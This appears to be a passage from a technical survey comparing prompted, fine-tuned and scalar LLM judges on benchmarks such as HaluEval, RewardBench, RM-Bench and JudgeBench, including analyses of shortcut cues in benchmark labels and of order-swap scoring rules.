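A user may care about a single quality, such as whether an answer is true. Huang and colleagues tested how well judges assess truth using *HaluEval* (2023), a collection of factual and invented answers to questions, replies in dialogues and summaries. A model was prompted to write the invented ones, which were then filtered using another prompt. The judge graded one answer at a time, and the grade was converted to a yes-or-no verdict using a cut-off, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

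Prometheus 7B scored between 44.5 and 51.0 per cent on the three parts, Auto-J between 53.1 and 63.1, and GPT-4 between 72.0 and 84.5. Some of this gap must come from differences in knowledge, since a small model can't check a fact it hasn't learned. But there is more direct evidence that the trained judges weren't applying the factuality criterion. When the researchers replaced the prompt that mentioned factuality with the judges' original wording, accuracy rose slightly in all six comparisons. On one safety test, however, the adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy by 15 points.

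The researchers also tried two standard ways of improving a prompt. One is to include a few solved examples, and the other is to ask for *chain of thought*, meaning that the judge explains itself before giving its verdict. The figures are accuracy on PandaLM's human-labelled test:

| Judge | Usual prompt | With chain of thought | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 68.2 | 68.0 | 41.1 |
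| PandaLM 7B | 69.0 | 68.0 | 69.0 |
| Auto-J 13B | 72.2 | (already explains first) | 68.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4 | 75.8 | 77.1 | 64.9 |

JudgeLM and PandaLM didn't produce the requested chain of thought. They wrote their verdicts in the usual format, which explains why their scores didn't change. Huang and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that both techniques improved the prompted models by a large margin. GPT-4 lost eleven points with examples, more than Auto-J did, and gained little more than one with chain of thought. The clearer difference is that the prompted models followed the new prompt.

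### Is a fine-tuned judge only a classifier?

From these failures Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a general model into a *task-specific classifier*, which sorts inputs into the categories it was trained on and has lost the ability to follow other instructions. To support this, they trained three new judges on each of the four training sets:

- Vicuna-7B, writing its verdicts as text.
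- Vicuna-7B with its output layer replaced by one that gives the verdict or score directly, much as in a scalar reward model.
- DeBERTaV3-large, an older kind of model that reads text but does not write it, about a twentieth of Vicuna's size.

The two Vicuna judges had the same data, prompt and training settings and differed only in the form of their output, a comparison few experiments make. The form made almost no difference. On JudgeLM's test, the text-writing judge scored 82.4 per cent and the direct one 82.2. On Prometheus's test, the correlations were 0.826 and 0.846. DeBERTa's results were close, at 81.3 per cent and 0.835. It scored much lower only on Auto-J's test (31.7 per cent against 47.6), possibly because many of those items are longer than the 512 tokens it can read.

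So a small classifier can match a much larger judge in-domain, and developers can't use high in-domain scores as evidence that their judge understands answers. A test that both models can pass can't show whether the larger one does anything more than the small one. The researchers also report that the three judges' scores on Prometheus's test correlated at 0.95 or more with one another but only at about 0.63 with GPT-4's. That is weak evidence, because any three models that had learned the same labels well would agree with one another.

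The bigger gap in the argument, which is about what fine-tuning takes away, is the lack of scores from before fine-tuning. The judges started from 2023 models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, which had little general judging ability to lose. In the JudgeLM experiments, prompted Vicuna-13B usually failed to produce a usable pair of scores. GPT-4 differs from these judges in size and knowledge as well as in training, so its lead can't be attributed to prompting.

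### Passing the doubtful cases to GPT-4

Huang and colleagues don't recommend abandoning fine-tuned judges, which are cheap and do well on familiar material. Their remedy, *CascadedEval*, lets the fine-tuned judge handle the cases it is sure of and sends the rest to GPT-4. It measures uncertainty from the token probabilities, using the *entropy*:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

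Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the judgment and $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$. A step where the judge puts 0.97 on "A" and 0.03 on "B" contributes about 0.13, while a split of 0.55 and 0.45 contributes 0.69. The method then subtracts the entropy of the original model, before judge training, so that the difference reflects how familiar the case is from the training data.

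The researchers sent the half of the cases with the lowest confidence scores to GPT-4. On PandaLM's test, this raised accuracy from 68.2 per cent for JudgeLM alone to 75.1 per cent, close to GPT-4's 75.8 at half the cost. Sending a random half would have given about 72 per cent, so choosing the cases by confidence added roughly three points. With Auto-J as the first judge, the combination scored 76.3 per cent, slightly better than GPT-4 alone. The subtraction step seems to matter little, since JudgeLM was about as accurate on average on the half it kept when the researchers used plain entropy instead.

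CascadedEval relies on a judge having low confidence when it is wrong. This assumption is most doubtful on LLMBar, because a judge that favors polished writing may be quite confident when it picks a polished wrong answer. The researchers report no cascade results for LLMBar.

### Newer answers and custom criteria

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* examines how judges perform when the models writing the answers change but the format and subject stay the same. The researchers trained judges on answers to olympiad-style maths problems from weaker models, which solved 17 to 26 per cent of the problems, and tested the judges on answers from stronger models, which solved 42 to 50 per cent. Every judge did worse on the stronger models' answers.

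That could mean that good models make subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any judge to catch. The better evidence is that retraining on the stronger models' answers helped in every case. The gain was small with ordinary fine-tuning and reached 7.6 points with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), in which the judge learns from a correct and an incorrect judgment of the same pair. The retrained judges also remained about as good on the older answers. Nearly all the judges did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training set.

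Specialised judges are still weak at applying custom criteria. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested Prometheus 2 and four safety filters on criteria such as whether an answer could harm a brand's reputation. It compared them with a prompted Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary chat model of similar size to most of them. All five did worse than Qwen on average. Prometheus 2 beat Qwen only at spotting personal information. One of the filters, IBM's Granite 3 Guardian, beat Qwen in four of the six categories Granite was designed for.

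Biskupski and Kleber suggest that Prometheus 2 did poorly because they asked for a yes-or-no verdict, which it had not learned to give, and supplied no reference answers. Another possible reason is its base model. Prometheus 2 7B is a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, and the same study had already eliminated the ordinary Mistral 7B for failing to reach 0.85 on its main accuracy measure, the F1 score. The comparison with Qwen may therefore show mainly that Qwen is the better base model. The study also used only 534 items and one human annotator.

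### A shortcut hidden in the labels

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, October 2026) includes the before-and-after comparison that the 2024 study lacked. It examines judges that read the log of an AI agent's work and identify the step where the agent went wrong. In one log, an agent looking for a book opens a drawer and finds it empty. At the next step, it reasons that the book has been accounted for and sets off to put it on the sofa. To catch this error, a judge should compare that step with the earlier ones.

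The test had 311 logs, each 30 steps long, from a text game. The benchmark's makers had planted one error in each log by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt. By accident, the steps after the planted error contained no written reasoning. Picking the last step with reasoning would therefore locate the error in 310 of the 311 logs, without any need to read what the steps said.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, on these logs and tested them on logs from other tasks. They trained each model twice. All four judges scored at least 99.7 per cent, while prompted GPT-4.1 scored 58.8. The researchers then filled the empty fields with plausible reasoning and left the error where it was:

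| Judge | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B (two runs) | 97.7 and 99.0 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B (two runs) | 35.7 and 30.9 |
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 9.0 |

The same 8-billion-parameter model lost 4.5 points before fine-tuning and more than 30 after it, so in this case fine-tuning caused the fragility. This supports the classifier argument much more strongly than the 2024 results do, although it comes from one set of logs with one method of planting errors.

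The larger judge, however, was still right on about 64 to 69 per cent of the logs after the change, compared with 54.7 per cent for GPT-4.1. It may have learned something about errors or used another shortcut. A simple word-counting classifier, given each step in isolation, found the error in every original log and in 91 per cent of the altered ones. Its most useful words included "already", "so" and "now". Running a classifier like this on the training data is an easy way to check for shortcuts before fine-tuning a judge.

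### FairJudge and better training data

Fine-tuning can also make a judge more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures the inconsistency of fine-tuned judges and of the Qwen2.5 models they started from. Training cut inconsistency from 0.429 to 0.213 for M-Prometheus-7B, a multilingual relative of Prometheus, but only to 0.369 for JudgeLRM-7B. The effect evidently depends on how the judge is trained.

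Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, blame the earlier failures on training data that never taught judges to adapt to new criteria or ignore irrelevant features. They went back to JudgeLM's 100,000 examples, dropped the pairs in which both answers were bad, and sampled the rest so that hard cases made up 16.8 per cent instead of 6.1. They added a written rubric and reasoning to each example. Training then had three stages:

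1. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the judge to apply the rubric.
2. DPO teaches it to prefer sound judgments to biased ones when the order, length or formatting of the answers changes.
3. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used for several other recent judges, rewards pairwise verdicts that match the scores of the single answers.

The result is FairJudge-8B, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also reads images. The figures are agreement with each test's labels, in per cent:

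| Judge | PandaLM test (human labels) | JudgeLM test | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 66.8 | 78.0 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 69.6 | 73.8 | 82.1 |
| FairJudge-8B | 76.8 | 78.8 | 84.8 |

FairJudge beat its base model on all three tests, including two that don't come from its training source, so training a judge need not make it worse on other material. Leaving out any one training stage lowered its score on PandaLM's test by one to three points. On a fourth test, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge they built with the same process as the training data, its pairwise verdicts matched its single scores in 65.5 per cent of cases, up from 60.6 for the base model. The two still contradicted each other in about a third of cases.

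Better training data explains only part of the improvement over the 2023 judges. On RewardBench, FairJudge scores 38 points higher than JudgeLM 7B, but the Qwen model was already more than 35 points ahead before fine-tuning.

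## RewardBench: chat, safety and reasoning scores side by side

The claim that prompting is enough for chat but falls short on reasoning and safety comes largely from one benchmark. In 2024 Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench and a public leaderboard, which had more than 140 entries by October of that year. Scalar reward models, fine-tuned judges and prompted models all take the same test, which consists of 2,985 pairs of answers in four categories:

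| Category | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Comes from a strong model, or has a rating of 9 or 10 | Comes from a weaker model, or has a rating of 5 or less |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Looks good but misses the instruction, or has a slightly lower rating |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one that sounds harmful | Does the opposite |
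| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code, or a reference solution to a maths problem | Code with a bug, or a model's wrong solution |

Lambert and colleagues took most of the pairs from existing datasets and checked them by hand. The largest group in Chat matches answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. Almost all of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, the instruction-following test on which the fine-tuned judges of 2023 did badly. The code pairs cover 164 problems in each of six programming languages, and the correct and buggy versions often differ by only one or two tokens. Random guessing scores 50 per cent.

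Each category score is the percentage of pairs the judge gets right, except in Reasoning, where the 447 maths pairs count for as much in total as the 984 code pairs. The original overall score also included a judge's average on four older collections of human preferences ("Prior"), at half weight:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Prior}}{4.5}$$

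ArmoRM-8B, the scalar model at the top of the original ranking, scored 74.3 on the older collections and 89.0 overall. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) uses the plain mean of the other four categories, which would give ArmoRM 90.8. The maths pairs account for an eighth of that mean.

### One judge of each kind

The GPT-4o scores from August are leaderboard results that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues reprint. The rest are from Lambert and colleagues.

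| Judge | Kind | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | Scalar | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | Fine-tuned | 93.0 | 47.1 | 83.5 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Prompted | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Prompted | 85.5 | 41.6 | 67.5 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Prompted | 96.6 | 70.4 | 86.7 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Prompted | 96.1 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 |

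The common summary has a clear basis in these scores. On Chat, the large prompted models do as well as ArmoRM. On Reasoning, ArmoRM leads Llama-3-70B by 19 points and the newer GPT-4o by 11. On Safety, it leads Llama-3-70B by 23 points and GPT-4o by 4. Lambert and colleagues concluded that the best scalar models outperform the best judges that write their verdicts.

Prometheus 2 is also a trained judge, but it beats prompted Llama-3-70B only on Safety, so even at face value the table doesn't show that training helps in general. The table also shows that prompting was enough for chat only when the model was large. ArmoRM is built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and a prompted model of the same family and size trails it by 11 points on Chat.

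### Why almost everyone does well on Chat

PairRM, a trained ranking model with 400 million parameters, scores 90.2 per cent on Chat but only 52.2 on Chat Hard and 49.0 on Reasoning, which is close to chance. Because such a weak judge does so well on Chat, that category is of little use for comparing good judges. ArmoRM and Llama-3-70B differ on it by two or three pairs.

The easy pairs also obscure a difference between the methods on 95 of the Chat pairs. For these, Lambert and colleagues picked two models whose answers have the same average length, so that a judge couldn't succeed by preferring longer answers. ArmoRM gets 96.8 per cent of them right, GPT-4o 89.5 and Claude 3 Opus 84.2. The answer counted as correct always comes from the stronger model, Llama 2 Chat 70B, so some of the prompted judges' apparent errors may be cases where the weaker model wrote the better answer.

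The older collections are better evidence about chat because most of their labels record human preferences. Lambert and colleagues also tested the judges against human verdicts from MT-Bench, which do not count towards the RewardBench score.

| Human preferences about | ArmoRM-8B | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (Anthropic) | 69.7 | 68.1 |
| Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | 87.8 | 89.1 |
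| MT-Bench answers | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Answers on online forums | 74.7 | 66.5 |
| Summaries | 65.0 | 66.7 |

GPT-4o matches or beats ArmoRM on everything except the forum answers. Some scalar models on the leaderboard had trained on other parts of these collections, which gives them an advantage over a prompted model. Scores in the high 60s may also be close to the best possible. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for such data at 60 to 70 per cent because its labellers often disagreed with one another. The chat half of the common summary is therefore right for large models, at least in the sense that a scalar model trained for the job predicted people's preferences no better.

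### Chat Hard and the choice of prompt

The prompted models do worse on Chat Hard, which also tests chat. Llama-3-70B scores 18 points lower than ArmoRM there, and more than half of that gap comes from LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, in which the wrong answer is a good reply to a similar but different instruction. Llama-3-70B gets 32.5 per cent of these pairs right, compared with 67.9 per cent for ArmoRM.

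Prompted judges are at a disadvantage on Chat Hard because LLMBar kept only the adversarial pairs that ChatGPT judged incorrectly and did not filter against scalar models in the same way. A prompted judge that shares ChatGPT's weaknesses will therefore score lower on Chat Hard than on a neutral sample of difficult pairs. But many scalar models also score below 50 per cent on Neighbor, so the filter doesn't fully explain the low scores.

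The results also depend on the prompt. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) has a model write criteria for each question and then judge the answers by them. The paper reports that GPT-4o scored 72.7 per cent on Chat Hard with a prompt that asks only for a verdict, 80.4 with the original MT-Bench prompt, which asks for a short explanation first, and 82.4 with generated criteria. The last score is higher than ArmoRM's and required no training. But generated criteria don't reliably help, since they lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score from 73.9 to 69.2 and GPT-4's from 80.2 to 78.0.

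### Where GPT-4o loses points on Reasoning

The Reasoning score combines two very different tests. Separating them changes the picture:

| Judge | Kind | Maths | Code, average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | Scalar | 98.7 | 96.0 |
| OpenAssistant Pythia 1.4B | Scalar | 95.1 | 60.0 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | Fine-tuned | 69.7 | 85.1 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Prompted | 66.2 | 90.9 |
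| Claude 3 Opus | Prompted | 61.1 | 96.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Prompted | 67.3 | 98.1 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Prompted | 72.5 | 97.3 |

GPT-4o is slightly better than ArmoRM on code, and GPT-4 Turbo reaches 99.4 per cent on the Python pairs. GPT-4o trails ArmoRM on Reasoning only because of the 447 maths pairs. Those pairs are weighted so heavily that they account for more than half of the six-point gap between the two models in the four-category mean.

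The maths scores look suspicious. The OpenAssistant model has 1.4 billion parameters and can hardly tell working code from broken code, yet it gets 95.1 per cent of the maths pairs right. A second small scalar model from the same project, built on DeBERTa, gets 4.3 per cent right, whereas a judge that knew no maths would get about 50 per cent. A model can only be wrong that consistently if the right and wrong answers differ in some way that is easy to detect.

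In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) identify one such difference. The correct solutions put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect ones put it after the heading "# Answer". The correct solutions are reference answers and the incorrect ones come from a language model, so they probably differ in other ways too. A scalar model that rates the boxed format higher will score close to 100, and one that rates the heading format higher will score close to zero. Lambert and colleagues had warned that the format of the reasoning pairs might contain misleading cues of this kind.

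The code pairs are less exposed to this problem because the two versions are nearly identical, but they may not be entirely free of it. The same DeBERTa model scores 0.6 per cent on C++ and 100 per cent on Python, a difference that has little to do with understanding code.

Part of GPT-4o's deficit in judging maths in 2024 is probably real, since earlier GPT-4 models were known to accept wrong solutions, but a different prompt seems to reduce it. Gupta and colleagues report that generated criteria raised GPT-4o's Reasoning score from 93.7 to 96.9 per cent. Both figures are well above the leaderboard's 84.9, apparently because the subsets were averaged differently. A simple average of GPT-4o's seven subset scores from Lambert and colleagues, in which maths counts for a seventh instead of a half, gives exactly 93.7. If Gupta and colleagues averaged both scores this way, 96.9 requires at least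 78 per cent on maths, even with every code pair right. If the code scores stayed the same, the maths score would be about 95.

### Training the same model in different ways

ArmoRM and GPT-4o differ in size, base model and training data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues ran a much fairer comparison, training both scalar models and fine-tuned judges from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on about 6,800 preference pairs. The labels came from people rather than GPT-4, and for most pairs three to five people compared the answers and wrote down their reasons. One fine-tuned judge learned to write such reasons before its verdict, and another to give only the verdict.

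In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) make a second comparison, testing their RISE-Judge, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, against the prompted chat version of the same model.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fine-tuned, reasons first | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 88.1 |
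| Llama-3.1-70B, fine-tuned, verdict only | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, scalar, standard loss | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, scalar, best version | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted | 96.6 | 76.1 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| RISE-Judge-32B, fine-tuned | 96.6 | 83.3 | 91.9 | 98.8 | 92.7 |

Chat scores hardly change with the method. Training raises Chat Hard scores by 7 to 16 points and Safety scores by 4 to 12, for both scalar models and fine-tuned judges. These gains compare each trained model with its own starting model (or, for RISE-Judge, a model of the same family and size), so they are better evidence that training helps than ArmoRM's lead over Llama-3-70B.

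The verdict-only judge is about as good as the standard scalar model on Safety and Chat Hard. This fits the earlier finding from the Vicuna judges that the form of the output makes little difference when the training data is the same. The two models differ by seven points on Reasoning, but that category includes the doubtful maths pairs.

Learning to write reasons made the Llama judge *worse* on Reasoning than the prompted model. The reasons were ordinary annotators' comments on why they preferred an answer, which are unlikely to teach a model to check a proof. RISE-Judge learned from a different kind of text, in two stages:

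1. GPT-4o judged pairs whose better answer was already known, checking each answer step by step. Yu and colleagues kept the judgments that were right in both orders of the answers, and fine-tuned the judge on 20,000 examples.
2. For pairs that GPT-4o had not judged correctly and consistently, the partly trained judge wrote several judgments of its own. Another 20,000 examples then taught it, through DPO, to prefer those that reached the right verdict.

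The first stage alone gave a score of 87.7, barely better than the prompted model's 87.0. Applying the second stage directly to the chat model gave 91.8, and the two stages together gave 92.7. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning which judgments were right rather than from imitating GPT-4o.

Half of RISE-Judge's gain in the mean score comes from Reasoning, where its training data matter most. Some of its training problems came from PRM800K, the dataset behind RewardBench's maths pairs. Yu and colleagues checked that no test items were in the training set, and they mixed the sources of the correct solutions so that the judge couldn't learn to prefer one style. Those precautions rule out simple copying, but the maths pairs are still in-domain for RISE-Judge. Yu and colleagues left some other judges out of their comparison because of what they call data leaking.

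Before the top RewardBench scores approached the maximum, fine-tuned judges had nearly caught up with scalar models. RISE-Judge scored 92.7, just over one point behind the best Llama-based scalar model. But fine-tuning didn't guarantee a high score. CompassJudger-1-32B, trained on 900,000 examples, scored 85.2, lower than prompted Qwen2.5-32B.

### Scores above 95 per cent

By May 2025 the top models had passed 95 per cent on RewardBench. Wang, Zeng and colleagues called it "no longer relevant" for comparing the strongest reward models, because scores had so little room left to improve and because of flaws like the maths format. They also objected that GPT-4 decided which answer was better in some Chat Hard pairs, which favours judges trained on GPT-4's preferences.

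The objection comes from Nvidia researchers with an interest in the matter. Several of them also built the Llama-based scalar models, the best of which scored 85.7 on Chat Hard, behind a competitor, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, at 91.4. The objection is still plausible because Skywork's training data included UltraFeedback, a collection that GPT-4 labelled. But it applies only to the labels GPT-4 supplied, not to the whole category.

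The Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page lists the benchmark as saturated. Its successor, RewardBench 2, replaces the pairs of answers with sets of four, one of which is right.

*reWordBench* (2025) reports that high scores on RewardBench are also fragile. All the top reward models it tested were sensitive to slight changes in the wording or form of the input that should not affect which answer is better. A language model wrote some of the paraphrases, and small manual checks suggested, but did not guarantee, that they kept the original meaning.

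*RM-Bench* (2024) removes the most obvious shortcut by having the same strong model write both answers, with people checking which is correct. It also includes longer and more heavily formatted versions of each answer, to test whether a judge still picks the correct answer when the wrong one looks more impressive.

Scalar models with near-perfect scores in RewardBench's Reasoning category did poorly on maths and code in RM-Bench. In results from Wang, Zeng and colleagues, Nvidia's best Llama-based scalar model scored 98.1 per cent on RewardBench Reasoning, but 64.3 on RM-Bench maths and 57.4 on code. Skywork's 27B model scored 96.1, 59.2 and 56.6 respectively. Both benchmarks take their code problems from the same collection, so harder problems can't explain the drop in code scores. Presentation clearly matters, since Nvidia's model was right 92.2 per cent of the time when the correct answer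 was longer or more formatted, but only 48.0 per cent when the wrong answer was. Safety scores differed much less between the benchmarks, from 95.1 on RewardBench to 90.3 on RM-Bench for Nvidia's model and from 91.9 to 94.3 for Skywork's.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues then trained a scalar model and a fine-tuned judge on the same new set of about 40,000 human-labelled comparisons, leaving out those with no clear preference. The fine-tuned judge writes a critique before scoring each answer. On RM-Bench, they scored:

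| Judge | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, from Llama-3.3-70B | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 |
| Fine-tuned, from Nemotron-Super-49B | 73.7 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 90.6 |

In this comparison, the judge that writes a critique first is about nine points ahead of the scalar model on maths and code, although scalar models had seemed strongest on reasoning on RewardBench. There is almost no difference on chat or safety. The training method may not explain the whole lead, because the critique-writing judge was trained from Nemotron-Super-49B, which is a reasoning model, and the scalar model from Llama-3.3-70B, which is not. Wang, Zeng and colleagues had first tried and failed to train the critique-writing judge from Llama too, and concluded that the method needs a model that already reasons before it answers. The critique-writing judge uses more than a hundred times as much computation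 per judgment as the scalar model.

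## JudgeBench: telling correct answers from plausible wrong ones

The correct and incorrect solutions in RewardBench's maths pairs come from different sources, so a judge can tell them apart by their format. JudgeBench avoids this problem by taking both answers from the same model. Tan and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They took questions with known answers from recent collections of exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming contests.
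2. GPT-4o answered each question several times.
3. A program marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o-mini marked them too, and the researchers discarded answers on which the two disagreed, which turned out to be correct answers in an unexpected format.
4. They kept a question only if GPT-4o had got it right at least once and wrong at least once, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one.

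This gave 350 pairs, with 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. The correct answers average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561, so a judge gains nothing by preferring longer answers.

The last step makes the test hard. GPT-4o tried 1,400 knowledge questions and gave both correct and incorrect answers to only 347. Tan and colleagues reasoned that a model that can't reliably answer a question will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. This puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage as a judge. They also made 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3 per cent on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8 per cent on its own, and GPT-4o overtook it with 53.9 per cent.

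### Three judges from one base model

Tan and colleagues tested all three kinds of judge on the 350 pairs. The prompted models in this table used the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to answer the question itself before comparing the two answers.

| Judge | Kind | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted | 38.3 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 33.3 | 40.9 |
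| Skywork judge, from Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | 51.3 | 54.1 | 73.2 | 33.3 | 53.4 |
| Skywork reward model, from Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 59.1 | 64.3 | 76.8 | 50.0 | 62.3 |
| JudgeLM-7B | Fine-tuned | 23.4 | 29.6 | 32.1 | 11.9 | 25.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Fine-tuned | 38.3 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 42.9 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Prompted | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

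The first three judges share a base model, and the scalar model scores nine points higher than the fine-tuned judge and 21 higher than the prompted one. With 350 pairs, a score near 55 has a margin of error of about five points either way, so these gaps are too large to be chance. The scalar models' success does not extend to coding, where four of the five that Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 50 per cent, which is what a scalar model would get by guessing.

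Apart from Skywork's, the fine-tuned judges that Tan and colleagues tested scored only 13 to 40 per cent. JudgeLM-7B scored 25.1 per cent, about what a judge would get by choosing at random in each order of the two answers. Its limit of 2,048 tokens meant the researchers often had to cut off the beginnings of the answers. JudgeLM reversed its verdict on 60 per cent of pairs when the order was swapped, and Prometheus 2 7B did so on 52 per cent. Of Prometheus's 700 verdicts, 73 were unusable.

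Even so, Prometheus 2 did far better than its base model, Mistral 7B, which scored about 7 per cent. Much of the improvement came from fine-tuning the model to give usable verdicts. Mistral chose answer A in 624 of 700 judgments with a plain prompt, and called a tie in 618 with the Arena-Hard prompt.

### What the both-orders rule costs

JudgeBench shows each pair of answers in both orders to judges that read the answers together, and it marks the pair wrong if the verdict reverses. Scalar reward models never lose a pair this way because they score each answer separately.

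For a judge that always picks one of the two answers, simple arithmetic recovers the accuracy it would have if it judged each pair once. Let $c$ be the share of pairs it gets right in both orders and $f$ the share on which its verdict reverses. Each reversal contains one right verdict and one wrong one, so the average accuracy of a single verdict is

$$s = c + \tfrac{1}{2}f$$

The fine-tuned Skywork judge never called a tie, and it reversed its verdict on 18.9 per cent of pairs. Its $s$ is therefore 53.4 + 9.4, or about 62.9 per cent, compared with 62.3 for the scalar model. The scalar model's nine-point lead comes entirely from the scoring rule. Skywork trained the two on different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, but it agrees with the earlier Vicuna result, where the form of the output also hardly mattered.

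The prompted Llama's deficit also shrinks. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same 350 pairs with their own prompts. When the model compared the answers side by side, it was right in both orders on 32.3 per cent of pairs, but 54.9 per cent of its single verdicts were right. When it graded each answer separately, it gave the correct one the higher grade in 46.3 per cent of pairs and tied on 26.9 per cent. Settling the ties by coin toss would give it an accuracy of about 60 per cent, within three points of the scalar model.

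This last figure is probably a little high by chance, since the same calculation gives about 55 per cent on PPE Correctness, a similar test with 12,700 pairs. But a gap of 21 points between a prompted 8-billion-parameter model and a scalar one clearly overstates how much worse the prompted model is at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The stricter score still matters to anyone who relies on individual verdicts, because if a judge would reverse itself on a third of pairs, asking it only once doesn't reveal this.

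### Judging a problem and solving it

Among ordinary chat models, the best prompted judge on JudgeBench was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 64.3 per cent, the same as the best scalar model. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, scored much higher without any training as judges. DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.1 per cent, OpenAI's o1-preview 75.4 and o3-mini up to 80.9.

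The o3-mini results are good evidence that the thinking itself helps, since only the effort setting changes. The model scored 70.6 per cent at low effort, 76.6 at medium and 80.9 at high. Its score rose from 69.4 to 89.8 on the reasoning pairs, but only from 63.0 to 67.5 on the knowledge pairs, because thinking longer can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

To see why reasoning helps, Tan and colleagues asked four models to solve the questions themselves and compared the results with their accuracy as judges. These are the percentages for three of them:

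| Model | Maths: solves | Maths: judges | Coding: solves | Coding: judges | All: solves | All: judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

The fourth, Llama-3.1-405B, solved 57.7 per cent and judged 56.9 per cent correctly. The models that solved more of the questions were also better judges. The close match between the percentages shouldn't be taken too literally, because there are only four models and guessing affects the two tasks differently. But the pattern makes sense, since a judge that can solve the problem has its own answer to compare with the other two, and reasoning models solve far more problems of this kind.

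The match does not hold within individual categories. In maths, the three models judge better than they solve, probably because a wrong step is easier to spot than to avoid. In coding, they solve much better than they judge. Claude wrote a working program for 88 per cent of the problems but picked the working program out of a pair only 64 per cent of the time. A judge can easily compare a numerical answer with its own, but two correct programs may look very different, and a faulty one may fail only on an unusual input.

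If judging is hard because solving is hard, a judge that already has the answer should need less reasoning. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 16 small prompted models the reference answer and asked them whether another model's solution was correct. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, was right 89.6 per cent of the time with a limit of ten tokens, which leaves no room to reason. Of the 13 models tested with both short and long outputs, eight did better with short ones on maths, where the job is mostly to check whether two numbers match.

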